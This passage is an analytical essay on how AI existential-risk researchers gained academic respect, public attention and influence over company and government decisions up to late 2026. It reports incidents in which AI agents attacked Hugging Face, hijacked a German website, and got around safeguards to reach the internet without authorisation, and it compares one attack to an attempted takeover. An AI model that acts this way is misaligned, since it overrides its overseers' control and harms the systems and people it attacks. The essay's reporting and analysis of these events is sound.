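Bostrom's comparison shows that universities had barely begun to study extinction as a subject of its own. That shortage of resources is much less severe for AI risk research now than it was when he wrote. The comparison isn't evidence of whether his colleagues looked down on him. Entomologists could compare their field with cancer research in the same way, and the result would not show that oncologists look down on them.

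### Signs of respect

Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics had regarded the field with the suspicion people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. But she called safety research a "super, super hot topic" in which university departments have no shortage of students. Applications to MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, and the programme is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard.

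Interpretability is popular with students, and Saphra and a co-author joked in a 2024 paper that it offered them advisers, funders and free pizza. But researchers who study language complained to Transformer that many newcomers to the field ignore the established conferences and reinvent existing methods. A fast-growing field with inexperienced members may well have a worse reputation among specialists than a small one with good members.

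Krueger's career shows how much the researchers' standing has changed. By early 2024 he was a professor at Cambridge and, according to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, had spent six months helping to establish the British government's AI Safety Institute. Bengio, who had blamed science fiction for the worry, now agreed with him. Krueger says he initiated the 2023 statement on extinction. Leading AI experts signed it, so it is hard to argue that they still think the worry is crazy.

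Krueger now feels that concern about extinction is finally going mainstream, but he says he has felt this before. He was hopeful at the time of the Montreal emails and again during the polite years around 2016. The subject did become more respectable both times, but he had wanted other researchers to change what they worked on, and he was disappointed when most did not.

### How reliable is the testimony?

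Krueger admits that he does not recall the conversation over drinks very well. He thinks there may have been a few more like it, but he remembers no specific ones until after Bostrom's book. He first wrote that Russell had begun to speak out after the book, then checked and found that Russell had appeared on a conference panel about the danger in 2013. He also seems to have written quickly. Around the time of the series, he told a reader that he was publishing a post every day and tried to write each one in an hour or two. These are reasons to treat his phrase "virtually everyone" with care, though they don't undermine his account of the emails, which he quotes.

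A larger problem is that we hear only from people who stayed in the field and chose to write about it. Suppose 100 students raised the subject with colleagues in 2013 and half were mocked. If half of the mocked students then left the field, but only a tenth of the others did, 25 mocked students and 45 others would remain. Only 36% of those remaining would have been mocked, so surveying them would understate how common mockery was. But people with a good story are more likely to tell it. If four-fifths of the mocked students who stayed wrote memoirs and only a fifth of the others did, 20 of the 29 memoirs, or 69%, would describe mockery. These numbers are invented, and the real bias could go either way.

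Carlini, who was once a skeptic, recalls in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* that he went to an OpenAI dinner about GPT-2, an early language model, to argue that the company's caution was unreasonable. He has since become more worried about AI, though he still thinks several other serious harms are more likely than "Doom". His story confirms that capable researchers openly resisted warnings about AI. But he describes a disagreement, not an insult, and some of what existential risk researchers remember as dismissal was probably disagreement too.

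Old forum posts and mailing lists would be a better source than memory. *From Paperclips to Bombs* examined 884 LessWrong posts from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release to see how people described the risk. A similar study could compare what researchers said in 2015 about their treatment with what they say now about how they were treated then.

### What outside studies add

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes overlapping groups, drawn together by effective altruism and concern about existential risk, that have merged into one community with its own ways of producing knowledge. Members meet on web forums, give one another careers advice, forecast when advanced AI will arrive, publish research and hold prize competitions. These activities support each other. A student might read *Superintelligence* with a campus group, choose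 a career through the forums, take a job at an AI company and spend her evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. Members also carry the community's ideas into the companies, universities and policy organisations they join.

This helps to explain why researchers can feel marginal while outsiders find them powerful. A person who gets her training, friends, job and reading from one community will notice that everyone outside it is indifferent, while an outsider will notice that its members seem to be everywhere. UC Santa Cruz (2025), announcing a talk by the study's lead author, Shazeda Ahmed, described artificial general intelligence as a niche thought experiment that policymakers and news media had come to treat as inevitable. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) used the disrespectful name "doomsayers" for the people who warn of extinction, but also called their view the loudest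 in the debate.

Much of what Ahmed and colleagues describe is normal. Physicists also have student societies, prizes and friends who work in the same building. Ahmed and colleagues' account would be more damaging if the community's habits led its members to accept bad arguments, and there is some evidence of that risk. Researchers quoted by Transformer warned that papers on AI systems that scheme against their users come mostly from a small set of overlapping authors, all from a close community that had argued human-level or superhuman AI could arrive soon. They compared this research with the study of language in apes fifty years ago, when hopeful scientists overestimated their animals' abilities. The critics take the danger of scheming seriously and want better experiments.

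The study has its own point of view. It appeared in a special issue of *First Monday*. According to Hendrix, in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors thought that a small group of rich industrialists limits what computer scientists can say in their own publications. The blurb for a podcast episode, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, goes further than the study's abstract. It describes a community "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency" and rooted largely in American hostility to China. That description does not fit Krueger, who in an email from Montreal blamed competition between countries and proposed, with a smiley, to start with world peace.

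### Who gains from a claim of neglect?

People who say that the field is small often want the listener to join it. *Now What?*, a LessWrong post about recruiting for AI safety, jokes about "the classic EA pyramid scheme argument" that someone who brings in two people like herself has doubled her impact. The post points out that if everybody reasoned this way, nobody would be left to do the research. The formula for neglectedness also gives recruiters an incentive to understate the field's size. If returns are logarithmic, a recruit who hears that the field has 400 people will think her contribution is 2.75 times as valuable as she would if she heard the true figure of 1,100. A recruiter can benefit from this without lying if he keeps using an old estimate.

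Donors hear the same argument about money instead of the number of researchers. Organisations that depend on grants have a reason to call their work underfunded, and funders have a reason to agree, because it makes their grants look more important. Similar claims appear outside existential risk research. Carlini writes that the large field of "responsible AI" has been warning about present harms for over a decade, and the editors of *First Monday* thought that mainstream computer science had no room for their criticism. When rival groups all say that the others get the attention, their statements are poor evidence of who gets it.

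The benefits of complaining about ridicule are less obvious. Few students want to join a field because professors laugh at it, and a young researcher who needs a job would do better to say that her subject is respected. In 2015 Krueger said this of his own subject, to colleagues whose respect he wanted. By 2026 he was working full-time on Evitable, his own project on the risks of AI, and writing for a general audience. A story in which experts laughed and later changed their minds suits that audience, because it encourages readers to expect that today's sceptics will change their minds too. Krueger chose different facts to emphasize each time, but the two accounts are consistent, since a subject can become more reputable while many people still mock it.

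The word "cult" is harder to explain as a recruiting tactic. Roko used it in 2010 to describe how the work felt from the inside, and Krueger used it to describe how strangers treated him in about 2016. Saphra, who works in a university and was not complaining, compared the field's reputation to that of someone recruiting for a religion. The three had different interests, and Krueger and Roko gained nothing from the comparison. Their accounts are good evidence that many people once regarded the researchers as members of a sect. That suspicion was partly a response to the arguments and surely also partly a response to the recruiting.

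## Public attention and influence on decisions

Whatever other academics think of the researchers, the public may discuss their warnings, people in authority may endorse them, and companies or governments may change their decisions because of them. These don't always happen together. For example, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the widely reported 2023 statement on extinction, and all three companies went on to train more powerful models.

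### Two surges of attention

Public attention built up over eleven weeks in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and eight days later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. A week later, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Time* for shutting down AI development. Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning, left Google in early May to warn about the dangers of AI, and the statement on extinction followed on 30 May.

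*Big bang, low bar*, a paper on risk assessment, lists the places where people had begun to discuss existential risk from AI, including 10 Downing Street, the European Parliament and the White House, where a press secretary had recently laughed at the question. But public interest faded, and by late 2023 Google searches for the subject had fallen back towards their earlier level.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, set off the surge in public attention in September 2026 when he left Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported over 110 million views within days, and Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* later reported more than 125 million. One person can account for several views, so the number of readers was smaller, but the post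 must have reached far more people than anything the field itself had published.

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns its general abilities from a huge body of data. Since this was his main work, he does not count as an existential risk researcher. His warning was probably more striking because it counted against his own work, which was to make the models more capable. He had also been at Anthropic for only four months and left before any of his shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value.

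People in the field then backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. According to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he added that current models are not an extinction threat, but that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Some people saw this as "fear marketing" ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. Coxon's lost shares are good evidence against that suspicion in his case. Hubinger still worked for the company, but telling investors that it has no plan for its most dangerous product would be unlikely to help sell shares.

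None of this was new. Axios pointed out that Hinton had already put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said a year earlier that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". But readers who doubted the theory could now look at recent incidents. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* mentions a Reuters report, published the weekend before Coxon's post, that a swarm of them had also hijacked a communally edited German website.

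Attention also differs from support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction had not produced sustained public mobilisation, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see little connection between extinction and their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommended talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. They work for campaign groups and a think tank, and they wrote ten months before Coxon's post, which may have changed how the public responds to warnings of extinction. But Axios also noted that Americans had soured on AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres long before they heard about extinction, so the field's warnings can't explain all of the public's hostility.

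### The charge of crowding out

AI ethics researchers complained in 2023 that this attention took attention away from their own concerns. The day after the statement on extinction, VentureBeat collected objections from several AI researchers. Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, had compared the constant talk of existential risk to a cyberattack that floods a website with traffic until nobody else can reach it. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face said it "takes the air out of more pressing issues" and helped companies argue that they should write the rules for AI themselves. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought it drowned out people from marginalised groups, who often notice harms first because they suffer them.

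Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere for AI, described "almost a topsy-turvy world" in which people publicly treated existential risk as the dominant view of AI, although it was a "fringe topic" at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference held that May. The few researchers who raised it there told her that they felt marginalised. Her account explains how both sides could feel ignored in the same month, since existential risk researchers were a small minority at the conference while AI ethics researchers there could see that the minority's subject was front-page news.

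Hooker also said that too many people worked on long-term risks given how poorly anyone could estimate them, though she thought it good that some did. This resembles Hanson's argument for waiting, but some people have to work on a risk before anyone can estimate it well.

Concern about extinction can crowd out concern about AI's present harms only if the two compete for something limited. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by Lajoie, Sridhar and two colleagues, argues that people and institutions can attend to only so much and take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so a whole society can fix on one danger. That is plausible, but the attention might come from subjects that have nothing to do with AI. Someone might read a newspaper article about extinction instead of the football results, and then read another about biased hiring software.

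It also matters whether we measure the amount of attention or the share. Suppose a newspaper runs ten articles a week on AI, eight of them about present harms. After a surge of interest it runs thirty, fourteen of them about present harms. Coverage of present harms has risen by 75%, while its share has dropped from 80% to 47%. An AI ethics researcher who said her subject was getting a smaller share of coverage and an existential risk researcher who said that the same subject had gained coverage would both be right.

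### Did present harms lose attention?

In late 2023, someone working in AI governance looked for evidence in government policy, Google searches, social media followers, grants and the history of environmentalism. He admitted that he was closer to the existential risk camp and that none of his evidence was conclusive.

The search data came closest to a test. He estimated how search interest in fourteen topics, people and organisations associated with present harms moved with interest in existential risk, controlling for interest in AI generally. The table gives the four results whose 95% intervals exclude zero, in standard deviations of each topic's search interest. The last column compares searches before and after the surge.

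| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk | 95% interval | Change after the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily M. Bender, a critic of large language models | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |

He names copyright as the only present harm that may have lost attention to existential risk, but his figures also show a small negative effect for "AI ethics", the result his opponents would care about most. Searches for AI ethics still rose strongly over the period, so any searches lost to existential risk were few compared with the fast-growing total. The estimates also assume that nothing else moved the two kinds of search together, and a single news story about both would violate that assumption.

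Grant figures also rule out an immediate collapse in funding for work on present harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, raising the annual amount from $114,000 to about $443,000. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Nobody knows what the foundations would have given without the surge, and grants approved in August may have been under discussion since the winter.

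The evidence from policy was mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more speculative dangers, and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four discussions about risks related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers had argued that an international meeting should concentrate on dangers that no country can handle alone. That is reasonable if another meeting addresses the other risks.

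*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about catastrophe, present harms or benefits, except for a control group, which read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, and how much impact they would have.

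The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. People still rated present harms higher than catastrophe, both on AI's capability to cause them and on their likelihood.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Difference | P after correction for many tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
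| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

One result favours the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe thought that present harms would matter less, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. Hoes and Gilardi ran the third experiment, with more people, partly to check such findings, and the drop did not reappear. Its published figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a drop of 0.42. Half of the participants in the second experiment were British and all of those in the third were American, so a difference between the countries could explain the change, but chance is a simpler explanation.

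These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or job losses, at least for the next few minutes. They don't test Riedl's charge, however. He told VentureBeat that research funding and attention are limited, "Unlike worry, which is in infinite supply", and the experiments measured worry. Participants could give every danger the highest rating, whereas a foundation has to divide its money among applicants and a parliamentary committee has to divide its time among subjects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the priorities of regulators.

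*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines, step by step, the charge that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. Critics say that talk of extinction increased the hype and investment around AI. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment made people worry about extinction. It accepts that executives who resist regulation and recommend self-regulation could distract from present harms, but questions whether they owe their prominence to talk of existential risk. It concedes that warnings could distract if they dealt only with systems that do not exist yet and openly played down existing harms.

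The strong version of the charge, that people worry less about present harms when they hear about extinction, is probably false. Existential risk researchers may still have taken money, expert time or places on official agendas from AI ethics researchers in particular institutions. Testing this would require following individual funders and committees over several years to see what they dropped.

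### Promises at AI companies

In July 2023, five weeks after the statement on extinction, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new Superalignment team. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the team never received the promised share.

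OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power, its scarcest resource, reflected some real influence, since a company rarely offers that much to people it doesn't take seriously. But nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it kept the promise, and nobody could force it to.

Anthropic went back more openly on a pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. Semafor reported that in February 2026 the company dropped the pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Judged by written policies, the researchers appeared to be losing influence at the company most sympathetic to them.

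Nine months later Anthropic delayed its next model anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the sequel to a September essay, Amodei (2026) wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that companies had to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph that made the news. Anthropic had put off pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable.

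Whether six weeks is a long delay depends on the comparison. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a company three months ahead would lose about half its lead in six weeks. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that worries about loss of control, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down. Even if three years were enough, six weeks would be only about 4% of that time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but he wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement.

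Anthropic's reassignment of staff may matter more than the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports, citing Amodei's essay, that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others are following. That would roughly double the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai counted at Anthropic in 2026, and would equal more than a tenth of the 1,100 people McAleese found worldwide a year earlier. Some of these jobs are in ordinary computer security, so not all would count as work on existential risk.

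All of these facts come from Anthropic. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, points out that no outsider saw the original start date and none will see the new one. It also found that Anthropic had told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in a filing of 26 October. The filing included the delay among the risks to the business and gave its purpose as protecting the model's weights from theft. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November. Eleven days later, Amodei presented the same delay to the public as a safety measure, while the company's products kept appearing on schedule. The newsletter still concludes that something was delayed, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. That seems right, and it makes the filing better evidence for the delay than the essay.

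On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, they propose to set thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They also say that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Existential risk researchers could hardly ask for a clearer endorsement, but no law would hold OpenAI to it, just as none held the company to its earlier endorsement of the Superalignment team.

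### Arguments or incidents?

The dates in 2026 suggest what made companies slow down.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause |
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| August | OpenAI pauses part of its training for two weeks |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
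| November | Anthropic puts off pretraining until January |

OpenAI's pauses followed incidents closely. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the September pause came after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The field's arguments had been available for two decades, and thousands of people signed the open letter asking for a pause in 2023, but no leading company stopped training then. The same arguments led to pauses only after the incidents, which suggests that the incidents were necessary.

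Amodei says that Anthropic's delay was different because it was "proactive" and not prompted by an incident or a credible concern about one. This is the best evidence that argument can influence decisions, but other motives could also explain the delay. Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models during the summer, and any company with valuable software has reason to protect it from theft. By November Anthropic also had a new stock market listing to consider. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes a Federal Trade Commission investigation of several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A cautious lawyer might have recommended a delay for reasons unrelated to extinction.

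Still, an incident doesn't determine how people respond to it. A company whose software breaks into another company's computers would normally fix the fault, apologise and carry on developing the next version. Its managers would stop training that version only if they believed a more capable model could do something much worse, and that belief comes from existential risk researchers. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents the Hugging Face attack as following almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover, except that the agents didn't see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take full control. Someone unfamiliar with the idea that AI systems might resist shutdown could read the same logs and see an unusually bad security failure.

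People who hold that view were also already inside the companies, and when the incidents came, the people deciding how to respond had been discussing such events for years. Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee in the week of Coxon's resignation. He thinks that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be about even. Amodei has worked on AI risk since 2016. Coxon told interviewers that his colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time".

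The incidents probably explain the timing of the pauses, and the arguments help explain why the companies chose to pause at all. The September pause is unlikely to have happened without the incident before it. Anthropic's delay might have happened without an incident, though perhaps later. Coxon's post may also have had an effect, since Amodei's first essay appeared four days later, but nothing shows whether Amodei had already written the essay when the post appeared.

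### Governments

In government, the clearest result of the 2023 surge in attention was a new kind of public body, the AI safety institute. Britain and the United States both announced one around the time of the British summit, and the British institute became the largest employer in McAleese's count. The institutes hire people from the field and give them access to models before release. Christiano was head of safety at the American institute from 2024 to 2026. Neither institute can forbid a company to release a model, and both governments have since removed "safety" from the institutes' names.

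Other gains were lost when the government changed. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. His administration became more interested in testing in June 2026, when he ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine the most advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The law firm thought he was reacting to the models' hacking abilities, which worry people who have no view on extinction.

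On 29 September 2026, three weeks after Coxon resigned, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor to check both, and have an independent committee of the board review the results. The monitoring covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. It is also meant to ensure that models don't gain access to computer systems in unintended ways, as was reported in the Hugging Face case.

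No authority enforces the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026) summed up his terms to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. In December, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* on the Czech news site iDNES.cz reported that Trump does not share the fear that AI could escape control and destroy humanity, and that he says its development cannot be slowed.

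He has nevertheless adopted the researchers' vocabulary. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order, signed on the same day as the accord, that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official use. Bostrom's 2014 book made "superintelligence" familiar as the name of a danger, but the government uses the word to advertise the technology's promise, so its frequency in official documents does not measure the field's influence.

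Amodei made three requests in his September essay, and the response to them is a fairer measure of that influence. He wanted companies to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety. The accord's outside auditors partly meet the first request. On China, the White House agreed to a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei applauded. Trump refused outright to govern the pace of AI, the request many existential risk researchers now care about most.

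The administration has kept working on the parts it accepted. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group's stated purpose is to keep America ahead in AI, but it must also report on the risks within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. Its members are considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies.

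Congress could go further than the president. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, and Lotz expects the coming shift of power in Washington to strengthen calls for restrictions. Amodei wants a federal law that sets a minimum and lets states be stricter. AI companies' support may not help, because Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned against letting them use safety to win rules that keep out competitors. AI ethics researchers made the same accusation in 2023.

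So far, the researchers' ideas have affected how closely companies watch their models more than how fast they may build them. On 3 December, officials met the companies to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and that its board committee should aim to meet by 31 January 2027. Missing either date would not break any law.
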